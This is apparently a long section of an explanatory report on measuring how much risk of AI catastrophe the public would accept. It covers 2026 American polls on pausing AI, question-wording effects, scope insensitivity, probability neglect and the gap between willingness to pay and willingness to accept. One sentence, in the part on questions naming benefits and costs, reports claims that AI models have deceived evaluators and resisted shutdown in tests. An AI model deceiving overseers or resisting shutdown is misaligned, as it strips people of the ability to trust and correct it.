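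Pollsters can also repeat a question in the same words. If the wording pushes the result up by ten points, it probably does so every time, so the change between two polls can still show how opinion has moved. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked the same core questions of about 1,300 adults in February and March and of a similar number in June and July. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has asked several times whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI. The share of adults who said no rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

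### American polls in September and October 2026

Several pollsters asked about the pace of AI in September 2026, when its dangers were in the news. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes how a researcher quit the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump resisted the idea because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage.

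AP-NORC polled adults from 24 to 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

Quinnipiac University asked a national sample of adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned, 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The pollsters also asked respondents to choose among four statements about what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two statements or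 gave no answer.

Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, while 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. In the same survey, 48% said that AI was already good enough and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted companies to continue because of the potential benefits. People who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 favored a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters favored one by 44% to 40%.

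CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, similarly reports from its own poll that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. In early October a Reuters/Ipsos poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters wanted new AI regulations and thought neither the administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough.

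Two polls asked about superintelligence, which one of them defined as AI that is "smarter than humans at nearly everything". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed in late September opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it if it were built. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, reports more support for restrictions, with about two-thirds of voters favouring a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. No newer poll on a pause or ban appears to have come out in November or early December 2026.

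Bryson Gillette, the communications firm that ran the late September survey, had carried out a larger one a year earlier for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue and published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. That earlier survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covered 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Nearly three-quarters wanted slow and heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe. A sponsor with a position can choose the questions and decide which results to publicise, so these figures need support from pollsters without a stake in the answer. The 2026 polls consistently show majorities for more caution, but they don't consistently show majorities for a halt.

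### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023 YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause on AI development. The research group Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question and still found about twice as many people in favour as against, 51% to 25%. Wording probably explains much of the gap between the two results, but the groups also polled different people at different times. A better test would randomly split one sample in half and give each half a different wording. With 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4.4 points, so a real gap of seven to ten points would be easy to detect.

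The answers that pollsters offer also affect the results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said "too quickly", almost the same as the 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. Only 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow, and 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone in its poll chose one of them. This suggests that people with no firm view tend to say "about right" when they can't say they are unsure. The similar shares for "too quickly" also suggest that the alarming news in September hardly changed how many people thought AI was moving too fast, unless the effects of the news and the different wording cancelled each other out. By contrast, the amount Europeans were willing to pay for an epidemic warning system rose sharply when COVID-19 arrived.

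Other polls on the same subject gave quite different results. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast in a May poll by the Economist and YouGov. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that only half of 1,502 registered voters said the same in September. The September poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a failed congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, so a sponsor who wants more control of AI doesn't always get the highest number.

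Support for stopping varies even more. In September, 48% of Politico's respondents wanted a pause, but only 30% of Quinnipiac's wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems. The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as a middle option. If the two questions were otherwise equivalent, 18 of the 47 percentage points for slowing down would have gone to a pause had Quinnipiac offered only two options. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, support for a pause was about twice as high as in Quinnipiac's. Sampling error is only two or three points in polls of this size, so the choice of options affects the results far more than sampling does.

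Earlier questions in a poll can influence answers to later ones. Someone who has just spent five minutes answering questions about how AI could kill people may be more willing to support a pause. Bryson Gillette's 2025 report presents benefits, risks and probabilities before policy, and if the interviewers followed the same order, respondents had considered the dangers shortly before answering the policy questions. Pollsters can check for this effect by changing the question order, as YouGov did when it re-ran its question about AI and human extinction.

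The poll *Trump and AI* (2026) could have had another kind of order effect. It asked 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September what they thought of Donald Trump as president, then of his AI policy, and only then whether they gave priority to safety or innovation. The earlier questions could have led his supporters to give the answer they associated with him, but 73% of Republicans still chose safety, compared with 80% of Democrats.

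### Questions that name a benefit, a cost or China

A question that asks only about pace lets people choose caution without giving anything up, but some pollsters have named something people might lose. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which the alternative to a careful approach was moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) contrasts strict regulation because of the risks with minimal regulation to promote innovation. The table compares these two polls with three of the September polls.

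| Source | Date | What a faster approach would bring | Cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | No slowdown in AI development | 86% require independent safety standards | 9% oppose them |
| Balara | December 2025 | A lead over countries like China | About 80% develop carefully | About 20% advance rapidly |
| *Trump and AI* | September 2026 | Innovation | 76% safety | 12% innovation |
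| Rutgers | August 2026 | Innovation | 59% strict regulation | 25% minimal regulation |
| The Express Tribune | September 2026 | Significant benefits from advanced AI | 48% pause | 31% continue |

In every poll, more people choose the cautious option than the alternative, though the lead shrinks as the cautious option becomes more drastic. Hardly anyone objects to safety standards or a careful approach, but just under half support a pause. How drastic the option is seems to matter more than whether the question mentions China or a benefit of AI. The polls differ in too many other ways to be sure. To test this, a pollster would have to offer everyone the same pause and mention China to only half of them.

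In the poll where 86% supported safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway. For those people a slowdown is an advantage, so agreeing to it doesn't show what they would give up for safety. Competition with China may be a weak counterweight to safety for a similar reason. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for AI policy, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

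None of the five questions specifies how large the benefits would be. "Significant benefits" could mean a better search engine or a cure for cancer, and in the models of p* these justify very different risks. AI Policy Institute (2026), a report on a think tank's June survey, gives a fuller version of the argument. Opponents of new rules say that acting too early would forfeit the gains from AI and lose ground to China. Supporters reply that AI models have already deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests. A question that included all of this would be fairer than one that mentioned only the dangers, but it would be long, and people might respond to whichever argument they read last.

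Some questions come closer to asking whether people want the AI future at all. In a survey reported by University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that "regardless of the potential benefits, it would be wrong to create AI". These people are at least open to accepting some risk in exchange for AI's benefits, while anyone who agrees with the statement has no positive p*. In response to another question, 35.6% thought it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given what it might bring. The survey asked about AI in general, so respondents may have been thinking of chatbots instead of superintelligence.

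In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 57% said the costs of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). The 57% could include voters who don't want even a perfectly safe AI future, as well as voters who want one but count a possible catastrophe among the costs. The second group could have a p* of 5% or 10%. A question about AI with no risk, like the one in the earlier invented poll, would separate the two groups.

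### What a vote to slow down says about p*

Wanting a short pause is compatible with almost any p*. Take the person from the earlier invented example, who scores the catastrophe, life without AI and the good AI future at 0, 80 and 100, and has a p* of 20%. If they have 40 years left, a six-month delay costs them an eightieth of the 20 points they stand to gain, or 0.25 points. Suppose the risk of going ahead now is 5%. Going ahead is then worth 0.95 × 100 = 95, while the good future after a pause is worth 99.75. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below

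1 − 95 / 99.75 = 4.76%

So this person should vote for the pause if it removes just a quarter of a percentage point of risk, even though the 5% they face is far below their limit. Someone with a p* of 1% would vote the same way. The poll would count both as supporters of a pause, and we could not distinguish them from its results.

Support for a permanent ban is more informative than support for a pause, because it means giving up the benefits for good. It implies that people either think the risk is higher than their p* or don't want the AI future in the first place. The superintelligence polls only partly measure support for a permanent ban, since people who oppose companies building superintelligence today might accept it in 20 years, or from someone other than a company.

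Politico's two questions give a little more information when combined. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity but only 48% wanted a pause, at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. Some of them may be willing to take a considerable risk for the benefits, while others may have had no opinion or thought a pause wouldn't work. Similarly, 31% wanted to continue but only 22% thought the risk was very small or absent, so at least 9% wanted to continue and did not consider the risk very small or absent. Both figures are minimums. Public First could calculate the actual ones from its data, but it still wouldn't know what probability each person meant by "moderate".

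People also want to slow AI down for reasons unrelated to extinction. In a survey of 2,064 adults in May, CBS News/YouGov (2026) found that 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his biggest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned the film *The Terminator*. If he says that AI is developing too fast, a pollster can't tell how much each of these fears contributed to his answer.

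Distrust of AI companies is another possible reason people want a slowdown. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Someone who distrusts the companies may want them to slow down because they expect carelessness, which is a belief about the size of the risk. Or they may dislike the idea of a few rich people getting richer, in which case their answer isn't evidence of their views on risk.

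Even people who fear an AI catastrophe may fear different kinds. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Someone more concerned about humans might be satisfied with strict controls on who can use powerful systems and not object to building them.

The age pattern has the same ambiguity. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), people under 30 are more concerned about the speed of AI than people aged 60 or over. This fits the earlier prediction that p* rises with age. But Gallup found that young adults in particular had become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs. They are also at the start of their careers, so they may have more to fear from a changing job market than people about to retire.

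Pollsters could find out which reason matters by asking people to assume away one at a time. They could ask a random half of the sample to assume that anyone who lost a job to AI would keep their full income. If support for slowing down fell from 64% to 44% in that half (invented figures), jobs would account for about 20 points. Another version could ask people to assume that a public body they trust, instead of a company, was in charge of development.

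Pollsters could also state the danger and the benefit. For example, they might ask, "Suppose AI would halve deaths from cancer but had a 2% chance of killing everyone. Should we build it, or never build it?" If different people saw different percentages, the answers would give a distribution of p*. But the closer a poll gets to measuring p*, the more it requires people to think about small probabilities, and avoiding those was the main reason for asking about a policy.

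### How AI ranks against other issues

Many people who want to slow AI down don't care about the issue very much. In the poll for Bores's organisation, AI ranked last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about, although half of them thought it was moving too fast. Jain found in early summer that 6% of registered voters put AI among their two most important issues.

The result looks quite different when pollsters ask about AI on its own. In a May Fox News poll, nearly eight in ten voters said it was extremely urgent (40%) or very urgent (37%) for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Both findings can be true, because a voter can think AI regulation is urgent and still care more about the cost of living. But voters can call AI regulation urgent without ranking it against other issues, which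 a government with limited time and money has to do.

In Jain's figures, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and 25% of the whole sample thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction gave AI priority, compared with about 5% of the others. One might have expected a much larger gap.

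These voters may tolerate a very high risk, or they may think that extinction is centuries away or that politicians can't prevent it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI. Some voters may also have said extinction was likely without having thought about it before the pollster asked, then forgotten about it after the interview.

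## The case that survey answers are not stable preferences

Every survey method described so far assumes that people already have a p* that a good enough question can uncover. Paul Slovic, who had helped run the 1978 survey of the League of Women Voters, doubted this. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), he argued that people often work out what they want while they are answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. Aldrovandi et al. describe later research suggesting that people's attitudes to risk depend on which events they can easily remember and on how they feel at the time.

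Slovic's best-known evidence comes from pairs of bets, such as an 8-in-9 chance of $4 and a 1-in-9 chance of $40. When asked to choose one, most people take the likelier win. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most put a higher price on the $40 one. People seem to look mainly at the chance of winning when they choose, but start from the size of the prize when they name a price. If p* works the same way, people might choose one AI future over another and yet name a higher acceptable risk for the one they rejected.

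The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman were sceptical for a different reason. In *Contingent Valuation* (Diamond and Hausman, 1994), they argued that since no market exists to check survey answers against, researchers have to show that the answers are at least consistent with each other. Suppose a household would pay $50 to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and then another $40 to cut it from 1% to zero (invented figures). Apart from small effects on its budget, it should be willing to pay $90 to go from 2% to zero in one step. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed this "adding-up" test, and they concluded that contingent valuation was unsuitable for assessing damages or for cost-benefit analysis.

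### Attitudes in dollars

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, thought that people without preferences report an attitude instead, meaning how strongly they like or dislike something. They described a study in which 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum considered some of 37 public problems, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Some visitors said what they would pay for a solution. Others rated the problem's importance, their political support for acting, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The four questions produced much the same ranking of the problems, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. The dollar amounts, like the other answers, seemed to express how much visitors cared about each problem.

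People judge one thing at a time, comparing it with other things of the same kind. Kahneman and colleagues asked museum visitors about damage to coral reefs and about multiple myeloma, a cancer that was becoming more common among the elderly. Visitors who saw only one of the problems rated the reefs as more important on average, 3.78 against 3.24. Those who rated a problem after rating the other put the cancer higher, 4.26 against 3.62. Similarly, the risk from AI might look enormous beside the risks of other technologies but less so beside cancer.

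Kahneman and colleagues did not think better surveys would solve the problem. They compared measuring the economic value of the whooping crane to measuring the ether, a substance physicists once wrongly believed in. But they thought large groups' average answers rank things reliably. On their view, a survey could still show which benefits of AI make people more willing to take a risk, even if it couldn't show whether their limit is 1% or 10%.

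### Paying for birds

The most famous evidence of scope insensitivity comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), a study that Exxon funded after the Exxon Valdez spill. The researchers recruited 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. The questionnaire described migrating waterfowl that died after landing in ponds of waste oil, and proposed regulations requiring covers for the ponds. Depending on the version, the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

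After the researchers removed unusable answers, the average payment was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The median was $25 in all three groups. Each average came from fewer than 300 people whose answers varied widely, so the study could easily have missed a one-third increase in the average payment. But it would very probably have detected a doubling, and the largest number of birds was 100 times the smallest.

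Kahneman and colleagues suggested that survey respondents imagine one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and offer to pay according to how that image makes them feel. The image is the same however many birds there are. They also cite a study of chlorinated drinking water in which the risk of death was 600 times as high in one version as in another, but people offered only four times as much to remove it ($15.23 instead of $3.78). People who imagine an AI catastrophe may likewise picture one terrible scene, whatever probability the interviewer mentions.

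### Probability neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect". *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that when people feel strongly about an outcome, they react to how bad it would be and give much less weight than they should to how likely it is. Sunstein expected people to pay more attention to probability when they could see what they were giving up by being cautious. One study he cites found that frequent travellers would give up less money and time than others to reduce a small risk of an air disaster.

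Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine that they might lose $20 or receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the median payments were $7 and $10. When the chance became 99 times as large, the median payment rose to 18 times as much for the money but only 1.4 times as much for the shock. The experiment was small and the choices were hypothetical. Many Labs 2, a large international project, repeated a related experiment from the same paper, about kissing a film star, and did not find the same result.

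A vivid description can have a similar effect. Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011) describes an experiment in which students could pay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. They offered about $60 on average after a plain question and $210 after reading how gruesome cancer can be. These answers imply VSLs of $60 million and $210 million, compared with $13,200 in the European virus survey. Most of the difference between the two studies comes from the size of the risk in the question.

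Some psychologists describe a milder version, in which people do respond to probabilities but give small ones too much weight. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve to people's choices between gambles for money. For losses, the weight given to a probability p was

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ), with δ = 0.69

A 1% chance then counts as about 4%, and a one-in-a-million chance counts as 72 in a million. Suppose someone gives this weight to the catastrophe and the rest to the good future. They would refuse any risk above about 13% if their scores for the three outcomes imply a p* of 20%, and any risk above about 0.13% if the scores imply 1%. Overweighting therefore matters most for cautious people. Rottenstreich and Hsee argued that the distortion is stronger for emotional outcomes, so these figures may understate it for extinction. However, Tversky and Kahneman tested no probability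 below 1%, so the curve is a guess below that.

### What neglect would do to p*

Overweighting the probability of catastrophe lowers p*, but a survey can still measure it. If people ignore the probability altogether, the survey result depends on which number the researcher happened to show them.

Suppose 45% of one group accept a 1-in-100 risk of AI catastrophe, and 55% of another group accept a one-in-a-million risk (invented figures). The median p* is then somewhere between these two risks, which differ by a factor of 10,000. The midpoint is 0.5% on an ordinary scale and 0.01% on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale barely mattered in the earlier invented poll, but here it changes the answer fiftyfold. A pollster who asked about only one of the two risks wouldn't notice the problem.

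Payments are just as unstable. The hypothetical household described earlier offered $200 a year to avoid one percentage point of risk, which implied a p* of 50% for an extra $10,000 a year. If it would also pay $200 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk, the same calculation gives a p* of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

### The same gamble in different words

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless officials acted. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. About 72% chose the certain programme. Other students read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.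 Only 22% of these students chose the certain programme. Later researchers have reproduced this result many times, often with a smaller difference.

People tend to avoid gambles when they think about what they could gain and accept them when they think about what they will otherwise lose. The AI gamble can be described either way. Aaronson's "Faust parameter" suggests a bargain in which someone with a tolerable life risks it for something extra. Bostrom's comparison with surgery for a fatal condition suggests that everyone is already dying and AI might save them. A survey that used Bostrom's description would probably find a higher p* than one that used Aaronson's, even if the benefits were the same.

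The way a question expresses probability also affects the answers. Slovic and two colleagues asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, compared with 21% when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The first version may have made them picture 20 violent people. Similarly, "1 in 1,000" might alarm people more than "0.1%", and "eight million expected deaths" might alarm them more than either, although all three describe the same risk of extinction.

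Even an arbitrary number can influence people's answers. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first said whether they would pay more or less than a given amount to save 50,000 seabirds a year, and then named their own figure. They offered $20.30 on average if the first amount was $5 and $143.12 if it was $400. Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. In an experiment by Desvousges and colleagues, 34% of people agreed to pay $1,000 to limit the damage from oil spills, but only 3% of those who named their own figure offered that much. Similarly, more people might accept a 50% risk of catastrophe when asked about that number than when asked to name their own.

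The economist Richard Carson, who led the Exxon Valdez survey, argued in *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) that we should expect such gaps, because each type of question gives people a different reason to exaggerate or hold back. But Kahneman and colleagues found a similar gap when people estimated the height of the tallest redwood, where nobody gains by exaggerating. This favours the sceptics' explanation for at least part of the gap.

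### Answers of zero

Some people won't name any acceptable risk. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for exchanging something sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for money. In one of his experiments, people read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him if he chose the other needs, and they thought less of him if he took a long time to choose the boy. When he had to choose between two children, taking a long time improved their opinion of him.

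Accepting extinction risk in exchange for higher incomes is a taboo trade-off because it weighs lives against money. Naming even a tiny acceptable risk can feel shameful, so some people will refuse to think about the question. If the benefit is lives saved by new medicine, the choice is more like deciding which of two children to save, and more people should be willing to answer. A researcher could test this by asking half the sample about higher incomes and the other half about a cure for cancer, then comparing how many in each group say they would accept no risk.

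Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca use the term "protected values" for values that people say they won't trade for anything. People with such values often object to an act itself, regardless of how much harm it does. This makes an answer of zero hard to use in the formula. If AI would benefit someone at all, a p* of exactly zero means that the catastrophe is infinitely worse for them than life without AI. They should then refuse a one-in-a-trillion risk in return for ending all disease. They should also support AI if it lowered the total risk of extinction, for example by making nuclear war less likely. Many people who answer zero would probably reject both conclusions, because they mean that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity.

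Others may mean that the risk should be as low as possible, or that they see no benefit in AI. Interviewers can ask people for their reasons, ask about a one-in-a-billion risk, or challenge the answer. In a 2000 study by Baron and Sarah Leshner, many people gave up an absolute position after trying to think of cases where the benefits would justify an exception.

How researchers treat answers of zero can change the result considerably. Suppose 30 out of 100 people answer zero. If researchers include them, the median is about the 20th-lowest of the other 70 answers. If they exclude them as protest answers, it is about the 35th-lowest. Researchers should therefore publish both medians and the number of people who still answered zero after the follow-up questions.

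### Surveys that pass the scope test

Carson's main reply is that scope insensitivity comes from bad surveys. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997), he counted more than 30 tests that offered separate groups of people different amounts of something. By his later account, 30 of them showed that people did not ignore the amount. He also reanalysed an early example in which Toronto residents would supposedly pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. He estimated from the published graph that they would pay about 50% more.

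He also had a specific objection to the bird study. Depending on the version, the questionnaire had also told people that "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the bird population was dying. Someone who cared about the species rather than individual birds had little reason to pay more in one version than in another. When the economist Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a shopping mall with shares of 1% and 10%, people offered considerably more for the larger share.

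In one of the two surveys that Carson considered the best, on pollution off Los Angeles, people offered almost twice as much to restore four species as to restore two. But Kahneman and colleagues pointed out that the smaller programme covered two obscure fish, while the larger one added the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, so people may simply have liked the birds more. Passing a scope test also requires only that the payment rise. The adding-up test is stricter, but Carson noted that students failed it even with coffee and pizza, so failing it can't prove that people have no preferences. Economists were still arguing about this test when Whitehead (2024) answered a list of 12 mistakes that Desvousges and two colleagues said he had made.

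The dispute was partly about legal liability. Carson points out that Diamond, Hausman and Kahneman had all given evidence on behalf of oil and chemical companies. Carson has worked for government agencies claiming damages from polluters.

Carson's evidence includes many tests, but it is less useful for AI because most of them compared larger and smaller amounts of something, whereas a survey of p* requires people to distinguish between probabilities. Carson concedes that people often misunderstand small probabilities, both in surveys and when buying insurance.

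### Pictures of the risk

He also points to a remedy. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, asked Americans what they would pay for a side-impact airbag. They told some people it would cut their yearly risk of dying in a crash from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000, and told others it would cut the risk from 2 to 1.5 in 10,000. The first reduction is twice as large, so it should be worth about twice as much. Before the interview, they posted most people one of three visual aids: a linear scale of risks, a logarithmic scale, or a sheet with 25,000 dots.

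Early results from 1,104 interviews appear in EPA's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999).

| Visual aid | Payment for the larger reduction, as a multiple of the payment for the smaller one |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10 |
| Linear scale | 1.37 |
| Logarithmic scale | 1.65 |
| 25,000 dots | 1.92 |

In the published version, Corso and colleagues concluded that people took account of the size of the reduction with any of the three aids, but not without one. Payments were consistent with strict proportionality only for the logarithmic scale and the dots. Each group was fairly small, and the true multiple for the dots could be from about 1.3 to 2.9. Still, the study shows that some neglect of probability is confusion about numbers. The EPA volume also mentions an American survey in which 32% of people did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller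 than 1 in 10,000.

A visual aid may also change how people approach the question. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) distinguishes valuing something by feeling, which is insensitive to amounts, from valuing it by calculation. A sheet of dots encourages people to calculate. Most people can think calmly about an airbag, so calculating is easy enough, but they may find it harder to stop picturing the end of the world. Some of the HIV patients contradicted themselves even when they were shown pictures.

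Dots would also need a different explanation in a survey about AI. In the airbag study, each dot can stand for a driver, but in a question about extinction, each dot has to stand for a possible future in which everybody lives or everybody dies. People who read the dots as individuals would see a few deaths among thousands of survivors. A risk of 1 in 100 would fill 250 of the 25,000 dots, but a one-in-a-million risk would need one marked dot across 40 sheets. The logarithmic scale is more practical for risks that small.

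Researchers could instead show each person several probabilities, which makes it obvious that the number matters. Kahneman and colleagues accept that people then respond to amounts, but found that people add the amount to their general feeling when they should multiply the two. Someone asked about both 1% and 0.01% will probably accept the smaller risk more readily, without treating it as a hundred times smaller.

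### Time to think

Deliberation gives people more help than a picture. Organisers bring a random sample together for a few days, provide balanced information, let people question experts and discuss the issue in small groups, and then ask for their views. About 500 American voters took part in one such event, America in One Room, near Dallas in 2019. Among Republicans there, support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79% to 40%.

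Supporters of deliberation regard the later answers as what people think once they understand an issue. A sceptic can reply that the discussion created a new preference, and that different experts or materials would have created another. With AI, the organisers would have to choose how to describe a future that nobody has seen, and participants would have no experience to check that description against.

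Researchers could test the sceptic's reply by holding several events that begin differently. One group might first consider a 1-in-100 risk and another a one-in-a-million risk, or one might begin with Aaronson's bargain and another with Bostrom's surgery. If the groups' answers started far apart and were close together after several days, people would have reached a view that didn't depend on the first question they heard. If the answers stayed far apart, p* would still depend on that question.

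## Paying to avoid a risk versus being paid to bear it

Even a consistent person can give different answers when asked what they would pay to avoid a risk and what they would accept to bear it, because these are different questions rather than two wordings of the same one. In *Life and Death Choices*, the economist Allan Feldman imagines a robber who points a gun at you when you have $1,000 in your pocket, and a benefactor who offers you $10 billion to sacrifice your life. Most people would pay the robber and turn down the benefactor, so the value they seem to put on their life depends on whether they are paying to keep it or being paid to give it up.

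Economists call the most a person would pay to avoid a harm their willingness to pay (WTP), and the least they would take to bear it their willingness to accept (WTA). The right measure for a survey about AI depends on what people are entitled to. If they have a right to a world without AI risk, the survey should measure WTA, the least compensation they would take for losing it. If AI progress is the default, it should measure WTP, the most they would give up to stop it.

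### How large the gap is

*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) covers 45 studies that measured both amounts, for goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. On average, WTA was about seven times WTP, but some very high results pulled this average up, and the median ratio was 2.6. The average ratio was 2.9 for ordinary private goods such as mugs and pens, but about ten for public goods and for health and safety. Protection from an AI catastrophe is both a public good and a matter of health and safety, so we should expect a large gap.

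The ratios were not significantly lower when people traded for real money. They may be underestimates for safety risks, because Horowitz and McConnell left out a road-safety survey in which 81% of people said they would never accept the trade.

*A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) also found a smaller gap for ordinary private goods than for public ones. The ratio of WTA to WTP was 3.3 overall and 6.2 for environmental goods. The analysis used logarithms, which give extreme results less influence. The gap was smaller when people had experience valuing the good, in real markets or in repeated trials, but nobody has that experience with the risk of extinction.

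If people demand ten times as much to bear a risk as they would pay to avoid it, p* is much lower. The hypothetical household that would pay $200 a year to avoid each percentage point of risk seemed willing to accept a 50% risk for an extra $10,000 a year. If it would demand $2,000 a year to bear each point, its p* is 5%.

### Why people demand more than they would pay

Many psychologists and economists attribute this difference to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one likes gaining it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) studied it with coffee mugs in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. In one experiment, they randomly divided 77 students into three groups. The sellers received a mug and said at which prices they would sell it. The buyers said at which prices they would buy one. The choosers had no mug and said, for each price,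 whether they would rather have a mug or that amount of money.

The median value of the mug was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Sellers and choosers had the same choice between a mug and cash, but owning the mug more than doubled the value people put on it. The gap disappeared when students traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a fixed sum, which suggests that the students understood the rules of the market.

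In 1991 Michael Hanemann offered an explanation, which doesn't require loss aversion, for why people demand more to accept a loss than they would pay to avoid it. If you sell a chocolate bar, you can use the money to buy another, so the least you would accept for it should be close to the most you would pay for it. But if nothing you can buy would replace what you lose, it may take an enormous sum to compensate you, while your income still limits what you could pay to avoid the loss.

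*Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Shogren, Shin and colleagues, 1994) tested this idea in auctions with 142 students. Some bid to swap a small piece of candy for a full-sized bar, and others named the payment they would accept for the opposite swap. By the fifth round, the average bids were 39 and 37 cents.

The students then traded risks of food poisoning. Some had a portion of ordinary food and could pay to exchange it for food that had passed strict safety tests. Others had the tested food and could accept money to eat the ordinary food instead. They all had to eat their portion before leaving with their money. In the first round for salmonella, students with the tested food demanded an average of $8,029 to switch, while those with the ordinary food offered an average of 61 cents. In the last four of 20 rounds, after the students had learned how likely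 and how serious the illness was, the averages were $1.62 and 55 cents. For three of the five germs, WTA remained three to five times as high as WTP. The results for the other two were less clear.

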